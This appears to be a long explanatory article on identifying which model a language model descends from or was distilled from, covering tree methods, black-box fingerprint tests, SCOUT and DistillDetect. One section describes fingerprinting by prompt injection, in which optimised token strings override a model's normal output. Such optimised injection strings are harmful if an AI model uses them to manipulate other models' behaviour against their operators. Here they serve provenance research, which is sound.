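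A hypothetical example with three models shows how little a distance matrix can reveal about their history. Suppose X and Y are 0.2 apart, and each is 0.6 from Z. Neighbour joining gives X and Y branches of length 0.1 and Z a branch of length 0.5, all meeting at one node. At least five histories could produce these distances:

| History of X and Y | Relationship |
|---|---|
| A developer fine-tuned X to make Y | Y descends from X through weights |
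| A developer fine-tuned Y to make X | X descends from Y through weights |
| Developers fine-tuned both from a fourth model | Siblings through weights |
| Y started from its own random weights and trained on X's answers | Y descends from X through data |
| Two developers trained X and Y separately on similar web text | Neither descends from the other |

Any three distances fit a three-leaf tree exactly if none is longer than the other two combined, so the good fit is not evidence for any of these histories. Adding more models can show whether X and Y are unusually close, but not why.

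### Models with two parents

Even if every similarity reflected ancestry, a tree built from outputs, like one built from weights, would allow each model only one parent. It therefore couldn't show both parents of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

With four models, distances can show that no tree fits. Consider these invented distances:

| | Student | Qwen | R1 | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
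| **Student** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Qwen** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **R1** | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Unrelated model** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

There are three ways to split four models into two pairs, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums must be equal. Pairing the student with Qwen gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, pairing it with R1 gives 1.2, and pairing it with the unrelated model gives 1.5. The two largest sums differ, so no tree reproduces these distances. Neighbour joining still produces a tree, which joins the student to Qwen and leaves out the student's closeness to R1.

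Biologists have the same problem with hybrid plants and with bacteria that exchange genes, so they use phylogenetic networks. One kind, a split network, shows conflicting groupings together. In the example, it would replace the tree's single inner branch with a rectangle. The sides of length 0.2 would separate the student and Qwen from the other two models, and the sides of length 0.15 would separate the student and R1 from the other two. Another kind of network draws an arrow to a hybrid from each of its two parents.

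A network can therefore show a second influence that a tree has to omit, but it can't show whether that influence was teaching. Shared training data or measurement error could produce the same rectangle. Yax and colleagues estimate that their similarities vary by about 0.04 depending on which prompts they use, so a very thin rectangle might reflect only the choice of prompts. Labeling one arrow "weights" and the other "text" requires records of the models' history, because the distances alone don't distinguish the two.

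Comparing trees built from different kinds of prompts might reveal more. On PhyloLM's mathematical prompts, OpenAI's text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were vaguely similar. On code prompts, the two later models were very close to each other and text-davinci-001 was further away. Yax and colleagues suggest this is because the later two descend from a model trained on code. Similarly, a distilled student might resemble R1 on mathematics and Qwen on other subjects, and a tree averaged over all prompts would hide the difference.

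### Black-box tests of fine-tuning

Several narrower tests check whether one particular model descends from another. They are black-box tests, which need a suspect model's responses but not its weights. Their developers mostly want to catch companies that fine-tune someone else's model and claim to have built it themselves, and they define related models accordingly. *STEMMA*, for example, counts two models as related if they are identical or linked by "model derivation", and as unrelated if they merely had similar training. That definition doesn't make clear whether a student trained only on another model's text counts as related to it.

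Nikolić and colleagues give a suspect model thousands of unfinished sentences and record its most likely next word for each. They do the same with a set of possible parents and with control models, then find the model whose words match the suspect's most often. If that model is a possible parent and its words match significantly more often than those of every other model, they identify it as the parent.

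With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents in collections that together contained more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of its identifications were correct. On the larger collection, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of true parents found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct identifications from 95% to 92%.

Precision falls because models can be similar for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Suppose a suspect model agrees with an unrelated model on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 37%. With 1,000 prompts, this difference could easily be chance (z = 1.4). With 3,000, it is statistically significant (z = 2.4), and the test would wrongly identify the unrelated model as the parent. The two models would be unusually similar, but that doesn't establish that one descends from the other.

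The benchmark labels no model as the child of a teacher that supplied only text, so the results don't show whether the test would detect that kind of descent. It includes DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, but only as a possible parent and a control. The test also can't identify both parents of a student that has two, because it names only the most similar model. It would identify R1 as a parent of DeepSeek's 7B student only if the student agreed with R1 more often than with its own base model. Even then, the benchmark's definition would make that answer an error.

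### Fingerprints from prompt injection

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) designs prompts for one base model instead of using ordinary sentences. Prompt injection means writing an input that overrides a model's normal behaviour. Hu and colleagues choose two related words, such as "cat" and "dog", and ask the model to output a random word. They then add a string of 20 tokens and adjust it until the base model is slightly more likely to output "cat" than "dog" and rarely outputs anything else.

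They repeat this for 300 pairs of words. A model fine-tuned from the base tends to keep most of these slight preferences, while an unrelated model matches them less often. The researchers set a threshold at the average match rate of 13 unrelated models plus 1.64 standard deviations.

Researchers tested a method for detecting whether a model came from a given base model, using 463 fine-tuned and 230 compressed versions of five bases. From text responses alone, the method detected 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned versions and 81% to 98% of the compressed ones, depending on the base. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the models that came from other bases. It also detected 64 of 70 models that developers had made by merging Llama 3 8B with other models.

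Hu and colleagues did not test any students trained only on outputs. One of their five base models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from text produced during R1's development. They looked for that model's fingerprint in its descendants, but not for R1's fingerprint in the model itself. A student would probably not acquire such a fingerprint from ordinary answers, because those answers would contain neither the strange prompts nor the teacher's responses to them. Still, subliminal learning makes it risky to rule this out without an experiment.

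### Tests that use the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that handles shared training data better. It relies on language models retaining recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The investigator takes examples from the original model's training data and measures the log-probability the suspect model assigns to each one. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, the investigator can subtract the log-probability that an independent reference model assigns to the same example. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these scores and the order of the examples in training.

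If the original developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect is independent of that training run, any correlation with the order is due to chance, so the test gives an exact p-value. A separate model trained on the same text in a different order should therefore count as independent, however similar its answers are. The researchers confirmed this with two Pythia models. Like Zhu and colleagues, they found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

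The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but become clear with enough examples. Across more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. One of these models, whose name indicates fine-tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations, had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶, so training on another model's text had not hidden where its weights came from.

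In the main experiments, every derivative had inherited weights from the model whose training order the researchers tested. They report no result for a student that inherited only text. Such a student might fail this test of independence even though it would pass the permutation test, because the order of a teacher's training data, unlike the numbering of its hidden units, affects what it retains and therefore the text it generates.

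Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that a model's own text contains information about the order of its training data. One method counts phrases the text shares with earlier and later training examples, and needed at least several hundred thousand tokens to work reliably. Another compares the original model with copies retrained on a reshuffled final portion of the data, and could succeed with a few hundred tokens. A student trained on billions of tokens from a teacher might absorb some of this information, but the signal would probably be much weaker than in the teacher's own text. If either method detected the signal, it would show that the student depends on the teacher's training run, but not whether through text or weights.

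The test also requires the order of the teacher's training data, which developers may be reluctant to disclose. An experiment is possible with OLMo and Pythia because researchers can obtain their training orders. One student, with its own random starting weights, could train on a large amount of text from an OLMo model. A control student could train on text from a second OLMo model that had been trained on the same data in a different order. If only the first student's probabilities correlated with the first teacher's training order, the correlation would have passed through text.

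## Can the teacher be identified from the student's text alone?

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) looked for the model that wrote a student's training text. Most black-box tests of ancestry look instead for the model that supplied a suspect model's weights. The teachers were five open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The students all started as GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and were fine-tuned on the teachers' summaries, explanations of multiple-choice answers, or responses to general instructions. The researchers then tried to tell from a student's new text which of the five had taught it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

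All the students started from the same weights, and none of the teachers came from the GPT-2 family. Any consistent difference between two students trained for the same task therefore had to come from their teachers' text. Most pairs of public models can't be compared this cleanly.

### Why overall similarity fails

The simplest approach is to give the student and the candidate teachers the same prompts and choose the candidate whose answers are most like the student's. Wadhwa and colleagues tried this using the cosine similarity of word counts and using BERTScore, which matches words with similar meanings using an older language model called BERT.

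When a student of Llama 3 8B answered science questions, its word-count similarity to its true teacher was 0.54, lower than its similarity to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral (both 0.56). On news summaries, word-count similarity was clearly highest for the true teacher (0.71, against 0.60 for the runner-up), but BERTScore was slightly higher for Llama 3 70B. Overall, the true teacher scored higher than a wrong candidate only about 52% of the time, probably because answers to the same question share most of their words whoever writes them.

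The researchers also tried using the probability each candidate teacher assigned to the student's text. A model usually assigns high probability to text it wrote, so a teacher might do the same for its student's text. This didn't work reliably either. For example, Gemma assigned much lower probability than expected to its own student's film-review summaries. GPT-2 students probably make mistakes that their teachers would not, and models also differ in how much probability they assign to text in general.

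Word choice carries information about who wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier matched responses to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, and shuffling the words within each response barely reduced its accuracy. The classifier could learn which words distinguish the models, whereas a plain similarity score gives words about the topic as much weight as words that reflect a model's habits. Its task was also easier than identifying a teacher from a student's text, because the models had written the responses themselves.

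### Patterns of grammar

Part-of-speech templates remove most of the topic from the comparison. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its grammatical category and looked for sequences of categories that recur across a collection of texts. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words, but both follow the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

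Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common four-word templates in the teachers' text and recorded which of them each text contained. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each template, to recognise the teachers' texts, and applied it to the students' texts. For comparison, they trained one classifier on sequences of up to four words and another based on BERT. The table gives the percentage of student texts that each classifier matched to the right teacher:

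| Task | BERT | Word sequences | Part-of-speech templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 46 | 58 | 60 |
| Summaries of biomedical papers | 55 | 68 | 71 |
| Film-review summaries | 40 | 44 | 54 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) | 44 | 56 | 69 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 38 | 48 | 51 |
| QuaRel (questions about physical relationships) | 35 | 50 | 59 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 51 | 56 | 55 |

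Templates did best on six of the seven tasks, but word sequences also did far better than guessing. Much of the improvement over plain similarity therefore came from training a classifier rather than from using templates.

These percentages refer to single texts, and an investigator would have hundreds from the same student. If 60% of a student's texts point to its teacher and the rest are spread among the other candidates, a majority vote will identify the teacher. But each percentage is an average over the students of all five teachers, so it could hide one student whose texts nearly always point to the wrong model. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report majority votes.

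Differences between base models could cause such errors. Shaib and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the templates in OLMo-7B's text were also common in its pretraining data. The model had already begun to learn them by its first saved checkpoint, after four billion tokens. A pattern that a student often repeats can therefore come from its own pretraining. The GPT-2 students shared a base model, so this couldn't explain the differences among them, but public models have many different bases.

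### How SCOUT corrects for ordinary closeness

Jang and colleagues call their test SCOUT. It uses grammatical patterns too, but instead of training a classifier, it measures how close the student is to each candidate and asks whether that closeness is unusual:

1. Give the student and all the candidates the same prompts (200 in most of the experiments), and keep the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
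2. Tag every word and symbol with its part of speech and count all sequences of three, four and five tags. A candidate's average counts over all its answers form its profile.
3. Discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least among the candidates.
4. Measure the distance between each of the student's answers and each profile, as 1 minus their cosine similarity.
5. Centre each distance by subtracting a baseline, which is the average distance from that profile to the other candidates' answers to the same prompt.
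6. Average the results over all prompts and scale them by dividing by the candidate's spread, the standard deviation of the other candidates' distances from its profile.
7. Select the candidate with the lowest score. If the gap between this score and the next lowest is below a threshold, abstain.

SCOUT decides which patterns to discard by converting the profiles to shares and dividing each pattern's standard deviation by its mean. A pattern that makes up 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.1% of four profiles has a ratio of about 0.07 and does little to tell the candidates apart. One that makes up 0.1% of three profiles and 1.3% of the fourth has a ratio of 1.3.

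Steps 4 to 6 give each candidate T the score

Z(T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

where N is the number of prompts, δᵢ is the student's distance from T's profile on prompt i, μᵢ is the baseline and σ is the spread. This invented example shows two candidates from a larger pool, with distances and baselines averaged over the prompts:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student's distance | 0.30 | 0.34 |
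| Baseline | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Distance minus baseline | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Score | −0.1 | −2.0 |

The student's raw distance from X is smaller, but the student is hardly closer to X than the other candidates are, and distances from X vary widely. Candidates are normally much further from Y than the student is, and their distances vary little, so the student's closeness to Y is unusual. If all the other candidates score above −0.1, the gap is 1.9. SCOUT would identify Y as the teacher with a threshold of 1.5 and abstain with a threshold of 2.

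Centring alone would have been enough to favour Y here, but it wasn't enough in one illustration from the experiments. For a single prompt, raw distances gave the correct teacher for eight of ten students, centred distances for seven, and the final scores for all ten.

Jang and colleagues set SCOUT's abstention threshold using other students whose teachers they knew, so an investigator needs a collection of known cases to choose a sensible threshold.

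### What the patterns look like

The patterns include formatting and stock phrases as well as grammar. Llama 3.3 70B divides its solutions into numbered steps with headings. Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Need third". Jang and colleagues found the same patterns in the students of these three models. Some of the patterns are very regular. Of 200 solutions by the older Llama 3 70B, 140 included a statement of hope that the answer was correct.

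Removing the formatting changed the most distinctive patterns of some models, but all the controlled students still showed a shift towards their teachers. The signal was strongest at the beginning of answers. With standardised formatting, the first 500 characters gave about 92% of the shift that SCOUT measured in the first 2,000 characters of the original text. Liu and colleagues had also found that sentences typical of the teacher were especially common near the beginning.

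Neither the length of the answers nor the teachers' sampling settings, which control how random a model's choices are, accounted for the results. Identifying the teacher by character count worked for every student of gpt-oss-120b but for no student of Qwen3-8B. The teachers' original answers had come from different sampling settings, so Jang and colleagues generated new answers from all three teachers with the same settings and trained 19 new students on them. Every new student moved more towards its own teacher than towards any other candidate.

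They checked this with a permutation test on 17 of these students, swapping teacher labels only among students with the same base model and training questions. Of the 15,552 possible assignments, the true one gave the largest average movement towards the labelled teacher (p ≈ 0.00006). Because the base model and questions were held constant, this is strong evidence that a teacher's text leaves a recognisable pattern in its student.

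### Tests with the teacher present and absent

For their main controlled tests, Jang and colleagues trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of the same three teachers. One group learned from answers to mathematics problems and another from ordinary conversations. As a developer probably would, they kept only the students that outperformed their base models, which left 19 in each group. The candidate pool contained the three teachers and Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students.

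Each group had two sets of test prompts. A detection counted only if both sets pointed to the true teacher with a large enough and statistically significant gap. The researchers then removed the teacher from the pool and repeated the test, in which case the right verdict was to abstain. They compared SCOUT with Wadhwa and colleagues' templates and with two commercial language models that judged which candidate's style was closest:

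| Method | Mathematics: teachers detected | Mathematics: false acceptances | Conversation: teachers detected | Conversation: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT without centring or scaling | 17 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Template classifier | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
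| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

SCOUT had the best combination of detections and abstentions. Centring and scaling helped mainly with conversation. SCOUT also detected 18 of 21 larger students, which had seven or eight billion weights, with no false acceptances.

SCOUT made no false acceptances in 19 trials, but its true false acceptance rate could still be close to 15%. At a rate of 14.6%, it would make no errors in 19 independent trials about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.146)¹⁹ ≈ 0.05. The true rate could be even higher, because this calculation assumes independent trials and many of the students share a base or a teacher.

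Suppose an investigator tests many models, 20% of which learned from a candidate in the pool. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 14.6%, only about 62% of the models that SCOUT matched to a teacher would have learned from a candidate. The tests don't show how often SCOUT would match a model trained only on human text to a teacher, because every student in them had learned from some model.

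The threshold may work less well for an unfamiliar teacher. Jang and colleagues counted four decisions for each student, using two sets of prompts, each with the teacher present and with it absent. SCOUT got 74 of the 76 mathematics decisions right when they set the threshold using students with other bases, but 58 when they used only students of other teachers. For conversation, the figures were 68 and 69.

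SCOUT still made no false acceptances for whole students in either case, partly because it required the results from both sets of prompts to agree. With one set alone, a wrong mathematics candidate sometimes stood out by a highly significant gap.

The results also depend on how many patterns SCOUT discards. Of the seven settings the researchers tried, only 10% and 15% avoided false acceptances in every group. At 25%, SCOUT accepted a wrong candidate for 13 or all 19 of the mathematics students, depending on how the researchers set the threshold. At 50%, these errors disappeared. Jang and colleagues describe 10% to 15% as a stable range, but their evidence comes from the same groups of students they used to evaluate the method, so an investigator with different candidates could not assume that this range would work.

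### Students that other developers trained further

Many public models have been trained further since they learned from a teacher. Jang and colleagues tested twelve models that other groups had made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Ten were trained further with rewards or self-play, without new text from R1. The other two were trained again on R1's answers.

The researchers used two sets of mathematics prompts, OpenMathInstruct and s1, and two sets of conversation prompts, OASST1 and Dolly. Each test had ten candidates, including R1 and other reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method matched to R1:

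| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| SCOUT without centring or scaling | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Template classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The template classifier's results confirm that single-text accuracy can hide consistent errors. On conversation prompts, the classifier matched nearly all students to the wrong model, even with 200 answers from each. With only five Dolly prompts, SCOUT was right for 11.7 of the twelve models on average, and with 50 it was right for all of them.

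R1's influence extended to conversation, even though DeepSeek's training text was mostly mathematics and programming. Raw distance was enough to identify R1 from mathematical answers, but the weaker trace in conversation was visible only after centring.

The score of twelve out of twelve covers little variety, though, because the models came from only two distilled parents and all had the same teacher. A method that always answered "R1" would also have scored twelve. SCOUT didn't always answer "R1", since it matched neither parent's base model to R1. But it couldn't abstain in this experiment, so it must have named another candidate for each base model, even if none of the ten had taught it. The answer "R1" is also only approximate, since most of the two parents' reasoning examples came from an earlier R1 checkpoint.

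### How long a signature lasts

To follow a teacher's signature through training, Jang and colleagues measured how much closer a model was to its known teacher than to the other candidates. This margin is the other candidates' average score minus the teacher's score. They compared it with the margin before the model had trained on the teacher's text. The measure requires a known teacher and an earlier checkpoint, so it can't identify an unknown teacher.

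They applied it to thirteen public series of checkpoints, including several OLMo models. The teachers were R1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B-Preview, GLM-4.6 and Mixtral. Further training included reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. The margin was above its starting value in all 68 measurements on the two sets of mathematics prompts. They took 26 of these right after the model learned from the teacher and 42 after further training.

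All twelve of R1's public descendants also kept a higher margin than their original Qwen bases. Seven had a higher margin than their distilled parents on OpenMathInstruct, but only three did on s1. Later training weakened the signature in many cases but did not erase it.

This persistence fits Shaib and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning and training on human preferences don't overwrite the templates a model learned earlier. It is weaker evidence that each signature belongs to one teacher. The margins of similar candidates can rise together, even though the margins of all the candidates add up to zero. A student that learns long reasoning from R1 might also move towards QwQ, which reasons in a similar style. Ruling this out would take a matching series of checkpoints for a student of QwQ. The controlled experiments included such comparisons between teachers, but not through later preference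 optimisation or reinforcement learning.

### Dream-7B and its two teachers

Dream-7B is a diffusion language model. It starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its developers taught it to follow instructions using data that included responses from both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Patterns of neighbouring words might have been a poor way to identify such a model's teachers, or one teacher's patterns might have obscured the other's.

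Jang and colleagues found that the margins for both teachers rose after this training. Both margins were still above their starting values in four models that other developers had made from Dream-7B. One of these, SARDI-Dream-7B, had been trained on more OpenAI text, but the GPT-4o signature also persisted in the other three.

A student can therefore carry signatures of two teachers. The margins don't show how much each contributed, because teachers differ in how distinctive their writing is and how close they are to the other candidates.

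SCOUT's verdict is less suitable for such a student because it can name only one candidate. If two real teachers have nearly equal scores, SCOUT abstains, even though the evidence for both may be strong. An investigator should therefore look at all the scores as well as the verdict.

### Missing and related candidates

SCOUT can only name a model in the candidate pool, which the investigator chooses, and the true teacher may be unavailable. Some teachers, such as the early R1 checkpoint, were never public, and others may be withdrawn while their students are still in use. When Jang and colleagues prepared their conversation tests, the service they used no longer offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they substituted Claude Sonnet 4. Without the true teacher in the pool, SCOUT can at best abstain or name a close relative.

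Adding more candidate teachers can make identification less accurate. Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on seven models trained on R1's text: DeepSeek's six distilled models and s1.1-32B. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT matched all seven to R1. When they added the other six models to the candidates for each test, SCOUT matched only one of the seven to R1.

The new candidates had learned from the same teacher as the student, so their answers may well have been closer to the student's than R1's were. Centring could add to the problem, because when the pool contains many models close to R1, R1's baseline falls and the student's closeness to R1 looks less unusual. But centring can't be the main cause, because raw distances also identified R1 only once.

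Related models are hard to tell apart even by their own text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier trying to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5 was right only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Text from a student of one of these models would probably contain even less evidence of which one taught it. Identifying a family of possible teachers may therefore be more realistic than identifying an exact version.

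The teacher is also harder to identify when a student and a candidate are similar for another reason, such as a shared base model. SCOUT corrects for how close a candidate is to the other candidates, but it applies the same correction to every student. Jang and colleagues prove that such a correction cannot, in general, remove a similarity specific to one student and one candidate.

### When a later teacher hides an earlier one

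The public descendants of R1 kept its signature through reinforcement learning, but training on another model's answers can change which teacher is identified. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students of one teacher on a second teacher's answers, SCOUT eventually attributed every student to the second teacher. The attribution did not change for students that received more text from their original teacher.

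The researchers then removed the second teacher from the pool to test whether SCOUT could still identify the first. After enough of the new training, it did no better than chance. The template classifier also eventually attributed every student to the second teacher, so the problem is not limited to SCOUT.

These students had still learned from the first teacher. The experiment had no control students trained only on the second teacher's answers, so it is unclear whether these students remained the first teacher's descendants through data.

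A better analysis of the same outputs may not help. Suppose an investigator has to decide between two possible training histories that are equally likely beforehand. Jang and colleagues show that the highest possible average accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories would produce. It is 0 if the histories lead to the same distribution of outputs and 1 if the outputs never overlap. With a distance of 0.2, no method could be right more than 60% of the time, and with a distance of 0 every method would be guessing. More answers from the student can increase the distance, but only if the histories still make some difference to what the student writes. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* draws on further evidence, an earlier checkpoint of the student.

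## Does an earlier checkpoint of the student help?

A released model reflects all of its training, so its answers alone may not show what one stage added. An investigator who also has a checkpoint from before that stage can measure the change. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, by Rawat, Chen and colleagues, presents DistillDetect, a method that relies on this comparison. Each candidate teacher answers the same prompts, and the investigator measures how much more probable those answers are under the released student than under the earlier reference checkpoint. The candidate whose answers show the largest increase in probability is the likely teacher.

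### Why the change is more informative than the level

Write ℓ for the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a candidate's answer. A lower ℓ means that the model finds the answer easier to predict. The candidate's score on that prompt is

f = ℓ(R) − ℓ(S)

where R is the reference checkpoint and S is the released student. This invented example shows averages over many prompts for two candidates:

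| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ under the reference checkpoint | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| ℓ under the released student | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Y is more likely than X to be the teacher. During the training, the student's probability for a typical token rose from 25% to 37% in Y's answers, but only from 55% to about 58% in X's. The final probabilities alone would point to X because its answers were already easy to predict before the training, perhaps because X writes in short, common phrases.

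Further training can make every candidate's answers more probable, for example because the student got better at mathematics. This doesn't affect the ranking if all the candidates gain about equally. The method depends on these equal gains, but they may not occur when the training teaches the student a whole new kind of writing.

The investigator needs token probabilities from both the student and the reference checkpoint, so the method suits models with public weights. The candidates can include commercial models because they only have to supply text.

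### From scores to a verdict

If the teacher is known to be in the pool, DistillDetect selects the candidate with the highest average score. An alternative rule sorts each candidate's scores from highest to lowest, compares the candidates rank by rank, and selects the one that scores highest at the most ranks. Rawat and colleagues report the result from whichever rule did better, which could slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

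They also count the prompts on which the true teacher scores highest. If the four candidates were ranked at random, the true teacher would come first on about a quarter of the prompts. The smallest p-value they report with four candidates is 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, which is (1/4)²⁰⁰, so at least one student's teacher must have come first on all 200 prompts. This shows a consistent lead, but by itself it is weak evidence of distillation. Models differ in style, so one candidate could lead on nearly every prompt even if the student had learned from none of them.

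When the pool may lack the teacher, the method uses the margin δ between the two highest average scores. It accepts the leading candidate only if the margin is significantly above a threshold τ, which the investigator chooses using students with known teachers. The usual test statistic is

t = (δ − τ) / (s/√N)

where N is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two leaders across prompts. Suppose τ is 0.07, s is 0.5 and N is 200. The margin of 0.35 in the example gives t = 7.9, which is clear evidence. A margin of 0.10 gives only 0.8, although it would be significant against zero (t = 2.8). With this many prompts, even models that learned from no candidate can have margins significantly above zero.

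The method also corrects the p-value for choosing the top candidate from several, and it requires that two sets of prompts identify the same teacher. Jang and colleagues adopted this procedure for SCOUT.

### Results with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues tested 19 small students of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, with Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher. The students had trained on answers to mathematics problems. DistillDetect identified the correct teacher for all 19. The researchers identified the teacher for only two of Llama's seven students, and none of the other twelve, when they used just the probability under the released student.

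The signal appears early in training. For one student, the method first identified the teacher after the student had seen only 32 of the teacher's answers, and this was true for each of the three teachers. The prompts also don't need to match the original training questions, since the method still identified all 19 teachers with programming prompts.

DistillDetect is less reliable at deciding whether the pool contains the teacher. Jang and colleagues repeated the test on their own students. This table shows both sets of results. The two columns of false acceptances count students that the method matched to a wrong candidate after the researchers removed the true teacher:

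| Test | Teachers detected | False acceptances, threshold from students with other bases | False acceptances, threshold from students of other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, mathematics | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, mathematics | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

The size of the margin depends heavily on the teacher. In the first test, the method detected all twelve students of the two teachers that write out long reasoning, but only one of Llama's seven, even though Llama scored highest for all seven. A threshold suited to the reasoning teachers was too high for Llama's students, but one low enough to detect them could accept wrong candidates elsewhere. An investigator therefore has no reliable threshold for an unfamiliar teacher.

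On public models, DistillDetect chose R1 from ten candidates for all six of DeepSeek's distilled models and for s1.1-32B. The threshold that worked best for the small students gave the right decision in only 15 of 28 trials on these models. After Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other students of R1, the method detected six of the seven models and accepted no wrong candidate when they removed R1 from the candidates. It missed s1.1-32B because the margin was too small on one of the two sets of prompts.

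### Hidden reasoning, hidden instructions and unsuitable references

These results for R1 depend on its visible reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. This seriously limits the method for commercial reasoning models, which often show users only a summary of their reasoning. A real teacher could score poorly because the investigator can't obtain the kind of text the student learned from.

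Instructions the investigator doesn't know about can cause a similar mismatch. For example, a developer may have told the teacher to answer in an unusual format, while the investigator asks the candidates plain questions. In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the training answers using a specialised prompt template, and the method identified the teacher of only two of four students.

To compensate, the researchers placed a few of the student's own questions and answers before each prompt to the candidates, so that every candidate would imitate the student's format. This raised the result to three of four, but the share of score comparisons that the true teacher won rose only from 65.9% to 67.1%. The added examples recover some of the hidden template's effects, but not its wording.

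For students that started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using the related, larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the reference checkpoint worked as well as using the exact starting checkpoint. But using the base version of either model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, never identified gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. With a base version as the reference, the measured change included the student's earlier instruction training as well as its training on gpt-oss-120b's answers.

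### Unusual characters in o1's answers

OpenAI's o1 and o3 often use characters outside ASCII, a basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. One such character is the bullet "•". To test whether students learn to do the same, Rawat and colleagues take each o1 answer and make a copy that replaces every non-ASCII character with a code, such as "\u2022" for the bullet. They calculate the DistillDetect score for both versions and subtract the copy's score from the original's. A positive difference means that training improved the student's predictions more for the original version.

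Four students trained on 1,000 of o1's answers had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Nine Llama and Gemma models, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3, had gaps between −0.073 and 0.037, and seven of them were within 0.01 of zero. Three of the nine gaps were still significantly positive, so the size of a gap is more informative than its p-value. The researchers treat the signal as a cue, not as sufficient evidence by itself.

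### Suspected links between released models

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They call the results a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions".

The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. The reference checkpoint was QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024. R1, released between the two, had the highest score on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. The researchers say this raises the possibility that Alibaba used R1's outputs to train QwQ-32B.

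The dates are consistent with QwQ having trained on R1's outputs, and the earlier version is a close reference. But the score reflects every change between the two versions. Reinforcement learning could have moved QwQ towards the long, exploratory reasoning that R1 also produces, without any text from R1. A useful control would be a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone. If R1 also had a clear lead for that model, its lead for QwQ would be much weaker evidence that QwQ trained on R1's outputs.

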